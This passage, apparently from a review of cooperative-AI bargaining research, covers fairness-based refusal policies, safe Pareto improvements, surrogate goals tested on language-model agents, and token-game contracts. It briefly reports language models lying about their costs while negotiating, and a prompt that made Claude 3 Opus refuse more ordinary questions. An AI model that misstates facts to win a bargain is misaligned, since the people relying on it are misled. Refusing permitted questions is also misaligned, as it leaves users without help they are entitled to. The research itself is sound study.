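In all three cases, the argument depends on what Bob expects Alice to do. If he had good reason to think that she wouldn't punish him for looking, he would look. DiGiovanni insists on stating Bob's expectation explicitly, and warns against saying only that he "doesn't want to be exploited" or "reasons as if he moves first".

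### Would capable agents learn to predict each other?

DiGiovanni considers three replies to this argument. The strongest is that capable agents would learn from experience. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who repeatedly play the same game against each other eventually come close to playing a Nash equilibrium, if their initial beliefs don't rule out what the others actually do. Agents could also study others' past behavior.

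DiGiovanni answers that Alice couldn't predict Bob's next choice from the record. His past decisions depended on what he believed about other agents at the time, and he has since revised those beliefs. The earlier bargains may also have had lower stakes, or a court to enforce them. This answer is good for a single very important negotiation but much weaker for routine ones. The Michigan students who played the smoothed demand game did end up close to its equilibria, but they played it repeatedly and could usually learn from each other's recent demands.

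Another reply is that rational agents can predict each other by examining their own reasoning. Pearce rejected this argument, and DiGiovanni's answer resembles his. There are many ways to reason without making an obvious mistake, so rational agents probably fall into several clusters that each reason alike. Similarity would help an agent predict only the members of its own cluster. So two copies of one AI system might predict each other very well, while systems with different histories might not.

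The last reply is that agents seem to play equilibria in practice. DiGiovanni thinks this is false, or at least needs evidence, because people often depart from equilibrium even in games far simpler than a choice among conditional commitments. The experiments on bargaining for lottery tickets partly support this view, since ideas of fairness affected the agreements in ways the theory hadn't predicted.

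A theorist might defend equilibrium by letting the agents be uncertain about each other's private information, as Myerson and Satterthwaite did. DiGiovanni considers this an improvement, but such models still assume that each agent knows what the other would do given any particular information. Alice doesn't know this about Bob, because she is uncertain which program he has strategically chosen.

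The earlier post disputes a more ambitious claim, that sufficiently capable agents will all end up committing to a fair demand. This would avoid conflict if every agent did it and had the same idea of fairness, but the post gives several reasons to doubt that they would. Agents may have to bargain over something important long before they are as capable as they could be, especially if they are in a hurry to commit. There is also no single best way to bargain for them all to discover, because what works depends on whom an agent meets. Agents will have learned to hold out if most of their opponents gave way, and to compromise if most were stubborn.

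Suppose instead that Alice commits to a fair demand and trusts Bob to respond sensibly. She then assumes that he will adapt to her, although she refuses to adapt to him. But he may have decided, for the same reasons, to make his own demand without regard to hers.

None of this makes conflict inevitable. DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* says it is apparently false that making clashing demands or risking a costly conflict is inevitable or rational. It argues only that the three ways of coordinating can't guarantee success, which seems right for agents that choose freely among conditional commitments. Rational choice does lead Ellingsen and Miettinen's agents into a likely conflict, but only because they can't make their commitments conditional on each other.

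According to the earlier post, capable agents should usually avoid catastrophic conflict, since more opponents will accept a fair demand than a greedy one. If Bob thinks there is a 90 percent chance that Alice will accept an even split, his expected gain from asking for 50 dollars is 45 dollars. Asking for 80 dollars would be better only if he thought the chance of her accepting that was above 56 percent. Most agents would probably have no reason to be so confident. But an agent could be that confident without making any mistake in reasoning, and one that doesn't much mind conflict would need less confidence to make the greedy demand.

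## Can bargainers with different ideas of fairness limit their losses?

Bargainers who disagree about what is fair can limit their losses by refusing offers they consider unfair only some of the time. If a bargainer refuses just often enough, the other side gains nothing by asking for too much, and the two sides still usually agree. But each time a bargainer refuses, both sides lose everything they would have gained by agreeing, and a bargainer has to know how much the other side stands to gain in order to refuse at the right rate.

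### Refusing some of the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the principle behind this policy in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). Suppose two agents get 12 each if they cooperate fully and 8 each if they don't cooperate at all. One proposes an arrangement that gives it 14 and the other 9. The other would gain 1 by accepting, but then anyone who could predict its behaviour would make it the same proposal.

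Refusing every unfair bargain also hurts both sides when they honestly disagree about what is fair. Suppose the proposer sincerely thinks that it should get 13 and the other 11. Yudkowsky advises accepting an unfair bargain only if the proposer also does worse than it would under the fair one. A bargain that gives the proposer 11 and the other 10 passes this test. Both get more than 8, and the proposer has no reason to exaggerate its fair share, because the fair bargain would have given it 12.

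*Ultimatum Game*, a page that Yudkowsky last updated in 2016, uses probabilities to create such outcomes. One agent proposes a division of $10, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair, but the proposer offers $4 and keeps $6. The responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6, so the proposer averages just under $5 and would have done better to offer $5. If the responder accepts 83 percent of the time, the proposer averages $4.98 and the responder $3.32. Together they lose an average of $1.70.

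If the proposer keeps g dollars more than the responder thinks fair, the acceptance rate must stay below 5/(5 + g), so the average loss is at least 10g/(5 + g). The table shows the results at this limit, where the proposer always averages 5 dollars. Its last column gives the rates at which people accepted such offers in an experiment that *Ultimatum Game* cites.

| Offer to the responder | Limit on acceptance | Responder's average | Average loss | People who accepted |
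|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $0 | 96% |
| $4 | 83% | $3.33 | $1.67 | 79% |
| $3 | 71% | $2.14 | $2.86 | 45% |
| $2 | 63% | $1.25 | $3.75 | 27% |
| $1 | 56% | $0.56 | $4.44 | 20% |

Small disagreements about fairness cost little. An offer of $4.99 leads to an average loss of two cents, whereas a responder who refused everything below $5 would waste all $10 over one cent. People are close to the limit when offered $4 but much harsher when offered less. A proposer who offered $3 would earn only $3.15 on average. People accept $2 far more often if the experimenter has forbidden higher offers, so they seem to react to the proposer's choice and not just to the unequal shares.

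Once the proposer has made an offer, the responder would gain by accepting any positive sum. The policy therefore works only if the responder sticks to it and the proposer can predict this, for example from the responder's reputation or by reading its program. A proposer can use the same policy. If a responder refuses anything less than 9 dollars, the proposer can offer 9 just under 5/9 of the time, so the responder averages less than 5.

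### Sets of acceptable outcomes

In a comment on the 2013 post, Stuart Armstrong suggested that each agent should get the share that the other considers fair for it. If the proposer thinks a $6–$4 split is fair and the responder thinks $5 each is fair, the proposer gets $5 and the responder $4. They could arrange this with a lottery that gives a 50 percent chance of the $6–$4 split, a 40 percent chance of the even split and a 10 percent chance of nothing. Together they lose an average of $1 instead of $1.67.

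In Armstrong's version, the proposer gets 5 dollars whatever it says the responder's fair share is, so a little spite or a small error might lead it to say 1 dollar instead of 4. Yudkowsky's version avoids this weakness by slightly reducing the proposer's payoff as it leaves less for the responder.

Scott Garrabrant's *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) generalises this idea. Each agent has a set of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. The agents choose an outcome that is efficient among those in every agent's set. To make sure that the sets overlap, Garrabrant requires each agent to have an acceptable response to whatever the others do. An agent's acceptable responses must also form a convex set and must not change abruptly when the others change their behaviour slightly. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees a combination of actions in which each agent's action is an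 acceptable response to the others' actions.

In one example, two agents each choose a probability of cooperating, which costs an agent 1 and gives the other 2. If both always cooperate, each gets 1. But each thinks that it should cooperate only 90 percent of the time while the other always does, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. So each refuses to let the other have more than 0.8, and lowers this cap by 0.1 for every unit by which its own payoff falls short of 1.1. The best outcome that both accept gives each a payoff u, where

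u = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − u).

The solution gives each agent about 0.77. On a graph of the two payoffs, the outcomes acceptable to both form a kite, with one corner where neither cooperates and the opposite corner at (0.77, 0.77). The payoffs depend heavily on the size of the penalty. With no penalty, as in Armstrong's version, each agent would get 0.8. If the cap fell by 0.5 per unit instead of 0.1, each would get 0.5.

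The overlap doesn't always contain a single best outcome. Garrabrant also describes an agent that considers any outcome fair as long as it cooperates. If its partner insists only on not getting the smaller payoff, they can agree on any outcome in which the undemanding agent always cooperates, however often the partner does. All of these outcomes are efficient and the procedure chooses one arbitrarily, so an agent that accepts too much makes the solution indeterminate again.

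### When some agents are easy to exploit

Mild penalties work best between two agents who honestly disagree, but they may not deter a proposer that doesn't know whom it is facing. Suppose most responders accept a $3 offer 70 percent of the time, which gives the proposer an average of $4.90, while a few "doves" accept it 90 percent of the time, which raises the average to $6.30. *Ultimatum Game* calculates that if more than 1 in 14 responders is a dove, the proposer does better to offer $3 than $5.

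The other responders can prevent this only by refusing more often. If a quarter of all responders are doves, the rest have to accept fewer than 65 percent of 3-dollar offers, and if half are doves, fewer than 53 percent. Doves might explain why people refuse low offers so often. In a comment on the 2013 post, Yudkowsky added that if a few exploitable agents make a greedier idea of fairness profitable, everyone has a reason to adopt it, and two greedy agents waste a lot when they meet.

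*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found something similar in a game of trading chips. People mostly offered as many chips as they asked for. Agents built on the language model GPT-4o often offered more than they asked for, and other language models readily accepted. Agents that used Bayesian statistics to press for good terms were often refused, but they still gained the most.

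### Agents trained on different standards

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when developers train agents separately and give them different ideas of fairness. In one of its games, the agents get 4 and 1 if both choose B, 2 each if both choose S, and nothing if they choose differently. A utilitarian would favour B because it has the higher total, and an egalitarian would favour S. A third standard, maximising the product of expected payoffs, would favour a fair coin toss between B and S. In the scheduling game with only slots 1 and 2, a fair coin toss would satisfy all three standards.

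Some agents used a form of tit-for-tat. They learned to cooperate in the way that maximised a given welfare function, a formula that scores outcomes for both agents together, and to punish a partner that did anything else. Others used LOLA, a method that has no explicit welfare function but accounts for how an agent's behaviour affects what its partner learns. Stastny and colleagues then paired agents from separate training runs. A score of 0 meant cooperation failed, and a score of 1 meant the result was the best possible according to at least one of the welfare functions.

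Separately trained agents usually cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where there is one obvious way to cooperate. In games with several ways to cooperate, scores fell slightly when the agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones.

The tit-for-tat agents also played a game about collecting coins. Always collecting a shared coin together gave the highest total payoff, but one agent gained more from this than the other. An agent trained to avoid inequality would sometimes let the disadvantaged agent take a coin alone. One pairing of agents with different standards scored 0.12, but the reverse pairing scored 0.92. In the first pairing, the disadvantaged agent probably took coins alone because its standard allowed this, and its partner punished it for cheating. With the standards reversed, it would have had no reason to take them. Stastny and colleagues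 did observe agents punishing partners that were only following another impartial standard.

They therefore designed agents that accept a list of welfare functions. If an agent sees its partner following a different function on the list, it picks again from the list at random, and it punishes only behaviour that fits none of the functions on it. In the coin game, replacing one agent in the worst pairing with a flexible one raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69, and two flexible agents scored 0.91. In the game with payoffs of 4 and 1, or 2 each, the agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had nothing in common.

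Flexible agents are easier to exploit, because when they meet a rigid agent they end up following its standard. Stastny and colleagues argue that this trade-off is unavoidable. Suppose that in the same game the first agent insists on the 4–1 outcome and the second insists on 2 each, and each uses a strategy from a Nash equilibrium that leads to its preferred outcome. The first agent can't get more than 2 against the second's strategy, because otherwise it would have a reason to deviate from the equilibrium that pays 2 each. For the same reason, the second can't get more than 1. They therefore get at most 2 and 1, the payoffs that Armstrong's version would give them, and constant punishment could leave them with much less. Agents that do better than this against each other are not playing equilibrium strategies, so an opponent could exploit at least one of them.

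### Later experiments

Levi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Danger Of Arrogance*, let agents learn which welfare function to use. They tested this in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If neither does, each gets −100. Agents that use methods like LOLA expect their opponent to adapt, so when two of them play each other, both drive straight on. Each agent could choose from three goals: its own payoff, the lower of the two payoffs, or equality. Over many rounds of training, each agent learned which goal gave it the highest payoff.

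When two such agents played each other, they gave up pursuing their own payoff directly and avoided the crash. Against a simpler learner that only adapted to them, they went back to maximising their own payoff. So they learned to be fair only to opponents that could hurt them, and to exploit the rest. This is encouraging for self-interested agents, but both sides chose from the same three goals and had many chances to learn. Two agents from different developers that meet once would have neither advantage.

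More recent experiments with language models give mixed results, mostly from battle of the sexes, a game that resembles the scheduling game with two slots. When models played it repeatedly in *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 came close to perfect coordination by the end, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies of one model, without communicating, did better than the Nash equilibrium benchmark in most two-player games, but open-weight models did worse than the benchmark in battle of the sexes. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found less coordination overall in this game when models could talk. But the usual version of the game is symmetric, so these failures may have nothing to do with different standards of fairness.

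Models that do reach agreement often choose a poor one. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested models on 160 negotiating tasks and found that they agreed easily, but only about 8 percent of the results for Claude and GPT-5.4 were both efficient and reasonably even.

Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, tested different standards directly by having pairs of models debate how to divide scarce hospital resources among patients. One model followed an ethical framework, and the other had either no framework or instructions to favour certain demographic groups. Their joint decision sometimes met standards of fairness that neither model's own proposal met. But neither model stood to gain from the division, so exploitation, the main difficulty in bargaining, didn't arise.

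### Problems with the method

To refuse at the right rate, a responder has to know the proposer's payoffs. Suppose both agents in the division example consider an even split fair, but one proposes to keep 60 dollars. If the proposer has the second agent's square-root payoffs, the responder can accept up to √50/√60, or 91 percent, of the time. If the proposer values money at face value, as the first agent does, the limit is 50/60, or 83 percent. The first agent therefore has a reason to pretend that it dislikes risk. If the responder believes this and accepts about 91 percent of the time, the first agent averages almost 55 dollars. Under the Nash rule, by contrast, the agent that disliked risk had a reason to hide it.

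A cautious responder can use the lower limit of 83 percent, which deters any proposer that dislikes risk or is indifferent to it, but it will then refuse more often than necessary. It must also consider the proposer's alternatives, since a seller loses little from a refusal if the next customer will pay the same price.

Lies about costs are harder to deal with. In an example from *Ultimatum Game*, a used car is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the only buyer. If both think it is fair to split the gain equally, the price should be $6,500. But if the owner claims the car is worth $6,000 to them, $7,000 looks fair, and a buyer who believes this has no reason to refuse. Language models already make false claims like this. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) includes an example from bargaining between two different models.

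Yudkowsky's policy discourages bargainers from lying about what they think is fair, but not about how much they value things. Its defenders can reply that other methods have the same problem. According to *Ultimatum Game*, Armstrong had proved that every efficient bargaining solution leaves an incentive to lie about one's utilities, and Yudkowsky responded by proposing his policy, which gives up a little efficiency for better incentives.

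The loss may also be larger than "a little". When a proposer believes they deserve 8 of the 10 dollars, the proposer and responder waste more than a quarter of the money on average. A proposer who knows the responder's policy and cares only about their own payoff will offer 5 dollars, and nothing is lost. The waste therefore comes mainly from proposers who misjudge the responder or who would rather lose money than accept a division they consider unfair.

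An opponent could also respond with a harder commitment. Suppose a program demands 9 of the 10 dollars and never changes this. If the other side gives in just under 5/9 of the time, the program averages just under 5 dollars, so its designer would have done better to ask for 5. But the designer may already have fixed the demand, expecting the other side to give in every time. The other side then averages only about 56 cents, though it would get nothing if it always refused.

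A more determined opponent could refuse to deal with anyone who doesn't promise to accept every time. The bargainer could make that promise only some of the time, but the opponent could then make demands about that choice too. Stubbornness can also be hard to interpret. *Ultimatum Game* points out that it would be foolish to refuse grain from a field because the harvest is unfairly small, since the field won't respond. A designer therefore has a reason to make their program look as unresponsive as a field.

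According to the page, nobody had derived a formal solution to this contest of commitments. It argues informally that if other agents follow the policy, an agent gains nothing by claiming more or less than they think is its fair share. The policy therefore still depends on a shared expectation that agents will penalise greed, but they don't have to agree on exactly what counts as greedy.

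## Can bargainers improve on conflict without agreeing on a division?

Bargainers can sometimes make conflict less harmful without settling who should get more. They change only what happens if neither side gives way, as the two assistants do when they fall back on slot 3. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) turned this idea into a general theory in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. The theory depends on the assumption that people or programs will play two games alike if the games have the same structure. This assumption is doubtful for people, but designers may be able to build software that satisfies it.

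### Improving a game without predicting it

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents play a game that leaves every agent at least as well off, however the original game would have turned out. Write G for the original game, G′ for the changed one, and O(G) and O(G′) for their outcomes, which nobody needs to know in advance. G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if it is certain that

uᵢ(O(G′)) ≥ uᵢ(O(G)) for every agent i,

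where uᵢ is agent i's payoff. The improvement is strict if at least one agent has some chance of gaining.

Most other ways to improve on a game require the agents to forecast how it would be played. Suppose each agent in the scheduling game thinks the other has an 80 percent chance of giving way. Each then expects 2.4 from holding out, for a total of 4.8, but no lottery over the slots is worth more than 4 in total, so they won't agree on one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add that agents may hide what they really expect, because an agent that claims to be sure of getting its way seems less likely to back down.

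The fallback to slot 3 avoids these problems. If the assistants make the same choices as before, each agent can see that the fallback never leaves it worse off, even without knowing how often the assistants would have clashed.

It is hard to get the assistants to make the same choices as before, because once a clash is worth 1, an assistant never does better by giving way than by holding out. If both hold out every time, they always meet in slot 3, and an assistant whose opponent would have given way gets 1 instead of 3.

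### The Demand Game

Oesterheld and Conitzer solve this difficulty by changing what the negotiators want. In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission it trusts to choose well. Each commission chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. If only one country has an army, that country gets 5 and the other gets −5, so raising an army is better whatever the other side does. Both commissions will therefore raise armies, and if both also demand the desert, the countries go to war.

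The parliaments can't predict what the commissions will demand, but they can give both commissions new instructions not to raise an army and to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war. The parliaments could enforce the second instruction, for example, by paying the commissioners according to the middle column of the table.

| Who demands the desert | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs in the new instructions | What the countries really get |
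|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3 and −3 | −3 and −3 | 1 and 1 |
| Only Aliceland | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| Neither | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

The commissions face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands. If the countries would have gone to war, each now gets 1 instead of −3, and otherwise nothing changes.

The false payoff of −3 is essential. If the commissions used the countries' real payoffs, demanding the desert would always be better than refraining, so both would demand it and each country would get 1. A country that would have got 2 under the old instructions would be worse off.

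How much the countries gain depends on how often they would have fought. In the one equilibrium that treats them alike, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, so there is a war one time in 16. The new instructions then raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If there would never have been a war, the new instructions leave both countries' payoffs unchanged.

A country that disarmed alone would get −5, so each parliament makes its instructions conditional on the other's. As in McAfee's program, the instructions can be to follow the new rules if the other side's instructions are identical, and otherwise to demand the desert with an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every safe Pareto improvement can be an equilibrium of a program game in this way, as long as the original game gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. The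 program game also has other equilibria, so the result doesn't show that each country would accept this improvement instead of holding out for another.

Requiring improvements to be safe also rules out some changes that every player would prefer on average. In the journal version of *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a game in which the players might end up with payoffs of 4 and 0 or of 0 and 4, although they could have had 3 each. If the two outcomes are equally likely, each player averages 2 and would prefer a certain 3. But switching to 3 each isn't a safe improvement, because the player who would have got 4 would be worse off. Safe improvements can replace wasteful outcomes with better ones, but they leave efficient outcomes unchanged, however unequal they are.

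### Do people and programs play similar games alike?

The argument about the desert needs two assumptions:

1. The delegates never choose a strictly dominated option, meaning one that always pays less than some other option, and removing such options doesn't affect what they choose.
2. If two games without such options have the same structure, the delegates play them alike.

Two games have the same structure, or are isomorphic, if we can pair up their options so that each player's payoffs in one game equal its payoffs in the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. In the Demand Game, the first assumption lets us remove the options without an army. The remaining game has the same structure as the game in the new instructions, so the second assumption applies.

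Neither assumption specifies how the delegates choose. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the two assumptions are consistent by imagining delegates who own a book with one page for every possible game structure. A delegate crosses out the dominated options in a game, finds the page for the structure that remains and plays the option given there. These delegates satisfy both assumptions, whichever options the book gives.

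The first assumption can fail if the delegates can make further commitments or will meet again. If the two commissions could sign a treaty of their own, for example, they might agree to disarm and share the desert, even though raising an army is the better choice for each individually. The parliaments could then no longer rely on the table's comparison, because the original game might not have led to any of the outcomes in the second column.

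The second assumption fails if people respond to something other than payoffs. Schelling's focal points are one example. Roth and Malouf's experiments with lottery tickets are a more worrying one, because players divided the tickets differently when they knew each other's prizes, although the structure of the game stayed the same.

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest treating any relevant context as information separate from the options and payoffs that define the game. The assumption then either doesn't apply or requires the new game to reproduce the context as well. This preserves the theory but makes it harder to use. A human commissioner who knows that nobody will die may well demand the desert more boldly, even if the contract's penalty is supposed to be as bad as a war. A program that receives only a table of payoffs can't react to this difference.

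### Comparing games without selecting an equilibrium

Similar reasoning can help an outsider who has to choose which game other people will play. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) call equilibrium selection "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem" and ask what one can conclude without solving it.

In their example, Alice and Bob could play any of three versions of Chicken. The first version contains a dominated option, and the second is the same game without it. The third has the same structure as the second, but each payoff x becomes 2x + 4, which is higher whenever x is above −4. Alice and Bob would do the same in the second version as in the first, and the equivalent in the third. Both are better off in the third version in every case, so a friend who wants the best for them should choose it, even without knowing who would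 swerve.

The friend reaches this conclusion by linking two comparisons into a chain. But under arbitrary assumptions about how different games are related, an improvement may follow only from all the assumptions together, so rules that combine only a few comparisons at a time can miss it. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the general problem is co-NP-complete, so probably no fast method always solves it. For a class of assumptions that includes their usual two, however, these rules are enough to derive every improvement that follows.

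They suggest using the method to compare auctions and other institutions that have several equilibria. Economists often compare these by their best or worst equilibrium, which can be a poor guide to what will happen. A safe improvement, where one exists, is better evidence, but many pairs of institutions won't be similar enough to compare this way.

They are more pessimistic about equilibrium selection than the method requires. Even if a future theory picked out one equilibrium in every game, bargainers who don't accept that theory today would still benefit from improvements that don't depend on it.

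### Simulated conflict

In a simulated conflict, two sides work out who would have won a fight and honour the result without fighting. Suppose two states dispute the territory from the discussion of war, which is worth 100 and loses a fifth of its value if they fight. The first state thinks it would win with probability 0.8, while the second thinks its own chance is 0.6. They therefore expect war to be worth 64 to the first state and 48 to the second. These add up to more than 100, so no division of the territory satisfies both.

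But they could both prefer a simulated war. The winner would get the whole territory, worth 100, instead of a damaged one worth 80, and the loser would get nothing either way. They don't have to agree on the odds, as long as both trust the simulation to produce the same result as a real war.

The states must also be no more willing to fight the simulated war than a real one. A state that would have given way to avoid a real war might risk a simulated one, leaving its opponent worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer address this by having delegates choose between demanding and refraining as if armies were involved. If both demand, a lottery over peaceful outcomes replaces the war.

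In practice, each state would also have to reveal its military plans to whoever runs the simulation, and the loser would have to hand over the territory, which raises the commitment problem Powell described. In some conflicts, people also gain from taking the risk itself. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that drivers who play Chicken win admiration for risking a crash, so a safe version of the game might not offer the same rewards.

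### Surrogate goals

Sometimes one side can make a safe improvement alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine two robots that share a resource. The first has an incentive to steal from it, so the second guards it closely, and their owners get payoffs of 1 and 2. If the first owner commits her robot not to steal, the second robot no longer needs to guard the resource, and each owner gets 4.

This is harder if the robots must also choose between two projects and each owner prefers a different one. An honest robot might value the projects differently from a thieving one, which could change the project they choose. The first owner therefore also has to give her robot goals that make the choice of project look the same as before.

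A surrogate goal uses the same idea against threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) credits the proposal to Tobias Baumann, who described it in 2017. Suppose Alice threatens to spend 100 dollars on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless his AI agent withdraws from a local market. Bob can make his agent care as much about preventing Alice from burning 100 dollars of her own money as it does about preventing the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, and the agent is as likely to give in as before. If it refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses the same 100 dollars, but Bob's business isn't attacked.

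Bob doesn't have to estimate how likely Alice is to make a threat or how often his agent should resist, as he would if he offered her money to leave him alone. Alice has no reason to object, whereas she would lose if Bob's agent committed to ignoring all threats.

The two threats must cost Alice the same, and she must believe the agent cares about them equally. If she thought it cared less about burned money, she would go back to threatening the advertisements. Even if it cares equally, she has no reason to switch. Bob could give her one by making his agent slightly less likely to give in to the original threat, but if Alice doesn't know about the surrogate goal, this also changes how his agent responds to her ordinary threats.

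### Testing surrogate goals in language models

In April 2026 Oesterheld and colleagues reported what they describe as the first experiments on surrogate goals. They tried four ways of making agents based on language models respond to a threat to burn money as they would to an ordinary threat:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, taught the model to respond to both kinds of threat in the same way.
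- A three-step procedure asked the model whether a message contained a surrogate threat, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asked for a response to the rewritten version.
- A variant of this procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The three-step procedure runs each step in a separate conversation, so the model that decides whether to give in is never told that the real threat was harmless. If the rewriting is accurate, the model receives exactly the input it would have received in the original situation. The procedure therefore doesn't depend on the model treating two similar situations alike.

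The tests used 101 scenarios, which GPT-4 drafted and the researchers corrected. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to pay for a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spread damaging rumours (the ordinary threat) or to burn the money that spreading them would have cost (the surrogate threat). The researchers sampled 20 responses to each threat to estimate how often the model gave in. Their main measure was the average squared difference between how often a model gave in to the ordinary threat before the change and how often it gave in to the surrogate threat afterwards.

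Fine-tuning came closest to matching the original behaviour, the three-step procedure was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The first two also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged and generally didn't make models give in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas.

The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 further scenarios, someone or something might burn money without making a threat, such as in an art installation. The rate at which models acted to save the money changed by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points with the procedure, compared with about 9 for the fine-tuned models. With the simple prompt, it changed by a little over 5 points if the model could reason before answering and by more than 10 if it couldn't. The simple prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on general ability tests, apparently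 because the model refused more questions.

These results show that designers can give an agent a surrogate goal without changing much else about it. But the experiments tested only the target of the threat. No opponent had to decide which threat to make or whether to believe that the agent cared about burned money, and surrogate goals depend on that belief. The agents' only options were to give in or refuse. A real business might answer hostile advertisements with its own campaign, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

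The researchers also had to adjust the models' starting behaviour, because some never gave in to threats, which would have made the test trivial, while others gave in to pointless threats almost as often as to real ones. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, so the three-step procedure produced usable responses in only 55 of its 101 scenarios. The fine-tuned model was a version of GPT-3.5 trained in April 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems.

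### Token games

Another side's instructions are easier to read if they are a program or a public contract than if the decision is made in someone's head. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), Sauerberg and Oesterheld studied commitments that need less openness, because the other side only has to check afterwards whether they were kept. One method is a token game, in which the players sign a contract, each write down a move, and reveal their moves together. The moves matter only because the contract specifies what the players must do after each pair of moves.

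Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2026 paper illustrates this with a game of Chicken in which the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0, whatever the first player does. The second player would always do better by swerving, so it never concedes in the original game. But conceding gives the players a total of 8, more than any other outcome, and a contract can make use of that.

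| Moves | Original payoffs | Token payoffs | What the contract requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 | A lottery: both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| First dares, second swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 | Second concedes, first pays 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1 and 5 | 3 and 5 | Second concedes, first pays 5 |
| Both swerve | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 | Second concedes, first pays 4 |

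Every original payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5, which is higher than v unless v is 5. The incentives don't change. In the original game, a player should dare only if the chance p that the other will swerve is above 5/6. In the token game, the expected payoff is 7p − 2 for daring and 3 + p for swerving, so the threshold is still 5/6.

The contract keeps a real risk of a crash, even though the players could agree to concede and share the 8. If a clash of token moves were harmless, both players would dare more often, and a player whose opponent would otherwise have swerved could lose. In the Demand Game, the parliaments could remove the war completely because the commissioners, who had other goals, still feared a clash. Here the players act for themselves, so the clash has to remain bad for them.

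### When payments or destroyed value help

For the same reason, token payoffs have to be a straight-line function of the original ones, such as 0.5v + 2.5. This limits which games a contract can improve. If an outcome is already efficient, neither player's payoff there can rise without the other's falling, so both must stay the same. A player with two different payoffs that must stay the same can't gain anywhere, because two points fix a straight line. A player also can't gain if a payoff between the player's lowest and highest must stay the same, because tilting the line around that point would lower the payoffs on one side of it.

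Sauerberg and Oesterheld use this reasoning to find exactly when an improvement exists. (An outcome "survives" here if it remains after the players remove dominated options.) In a two-player game where players can promise to destroy some of their own payoff, there is an improvement in two cases:

- No surviving outcome is efficient in the full game.
- The efficient surviving outcomes all have the same pair of payoffs, which includes the best surviving payoff of a player who also has some other surviving payoff.

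Surprisingly, destroying value can help. In one of their games, an outcome worth 4 to the first player and 0 to the second has to become worth 5 and 0, because the first player's payoffs must all rise along a line and the second's must stay the same. The players cannot produce 5 and 0 directly, but they can produce 5 each, so the contract requires the second player to destroy its 5. If the second player could keep the 5, it would have a reason to play differently. When an improvement requires destroying value, only one of the two players can gain from it.

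If players can pay each other, they can improve on conflict when no surviving outcome has the largest total payoff available in the game. They can also do so when some player gets the same payoff in every surviving outcome with that total, this payoff is the player's best or worst, and the player has at least one other surviving payoff.

Suppose that in Chicken without the option to concede, the first player gets 6 instead of 5 for daring when the other swerves. That outcome now has the largest total payoff, 7, and 6 is the first player's best payoff. Then changing each of the first player's payoffs from v to 0.8v + 1.2, while leaving the second player's unchanged, is a safe improvement. For example, when only the second player dares, the first player's payoff rises from 1 to 2 and the second player's stays at 5.

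In ordinary symmetric Chicken, payments can't help. The outcomes (5, 1), (1, 5) and (3, 3) all have the largest total payoff, 6, so each player has several payoffs that must stay the same. The scheduling game has the same problem, since slots 1 and 2 each have a total payoff of 4. The fallback to slot 3 still works there, but only if assistants with suitable instructions make the choices and keep treating a clash as worth nothing.

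Sauerberg and Oesterheld also suggest using an outside investor to improve symmetric Chicken. If both token moves are "dare", the players swerve in reality and share a total of 6, but they must pay the investor 24. That leaves them with −9 each, as in a crash. The investor pays for this contract in advance, and the players split the price. In the equilibrium where each player dares one time in six, a crash would happen one time in 36, so the contract is worth two thirds of a unit. If the investor pays that much, the players' average total rises from 5.33 to 6, the most the game allows.

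The scheme works in almost every game where the total payoff can vary, but it relies on strong assumptions. The players must not commit to any moves before the sale, and they must not learn the price until they have played, because they could infer from it what the investor expects. The investor must also have no way to influence the players, even though it would profit from a clash.

### How often improvements exist

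To see how widely these methods apply, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 by 3 options to 9 by 9. They drew each payoff independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, then searched for several kinds of safe improvement. The table combines the results for all 350,000 games.

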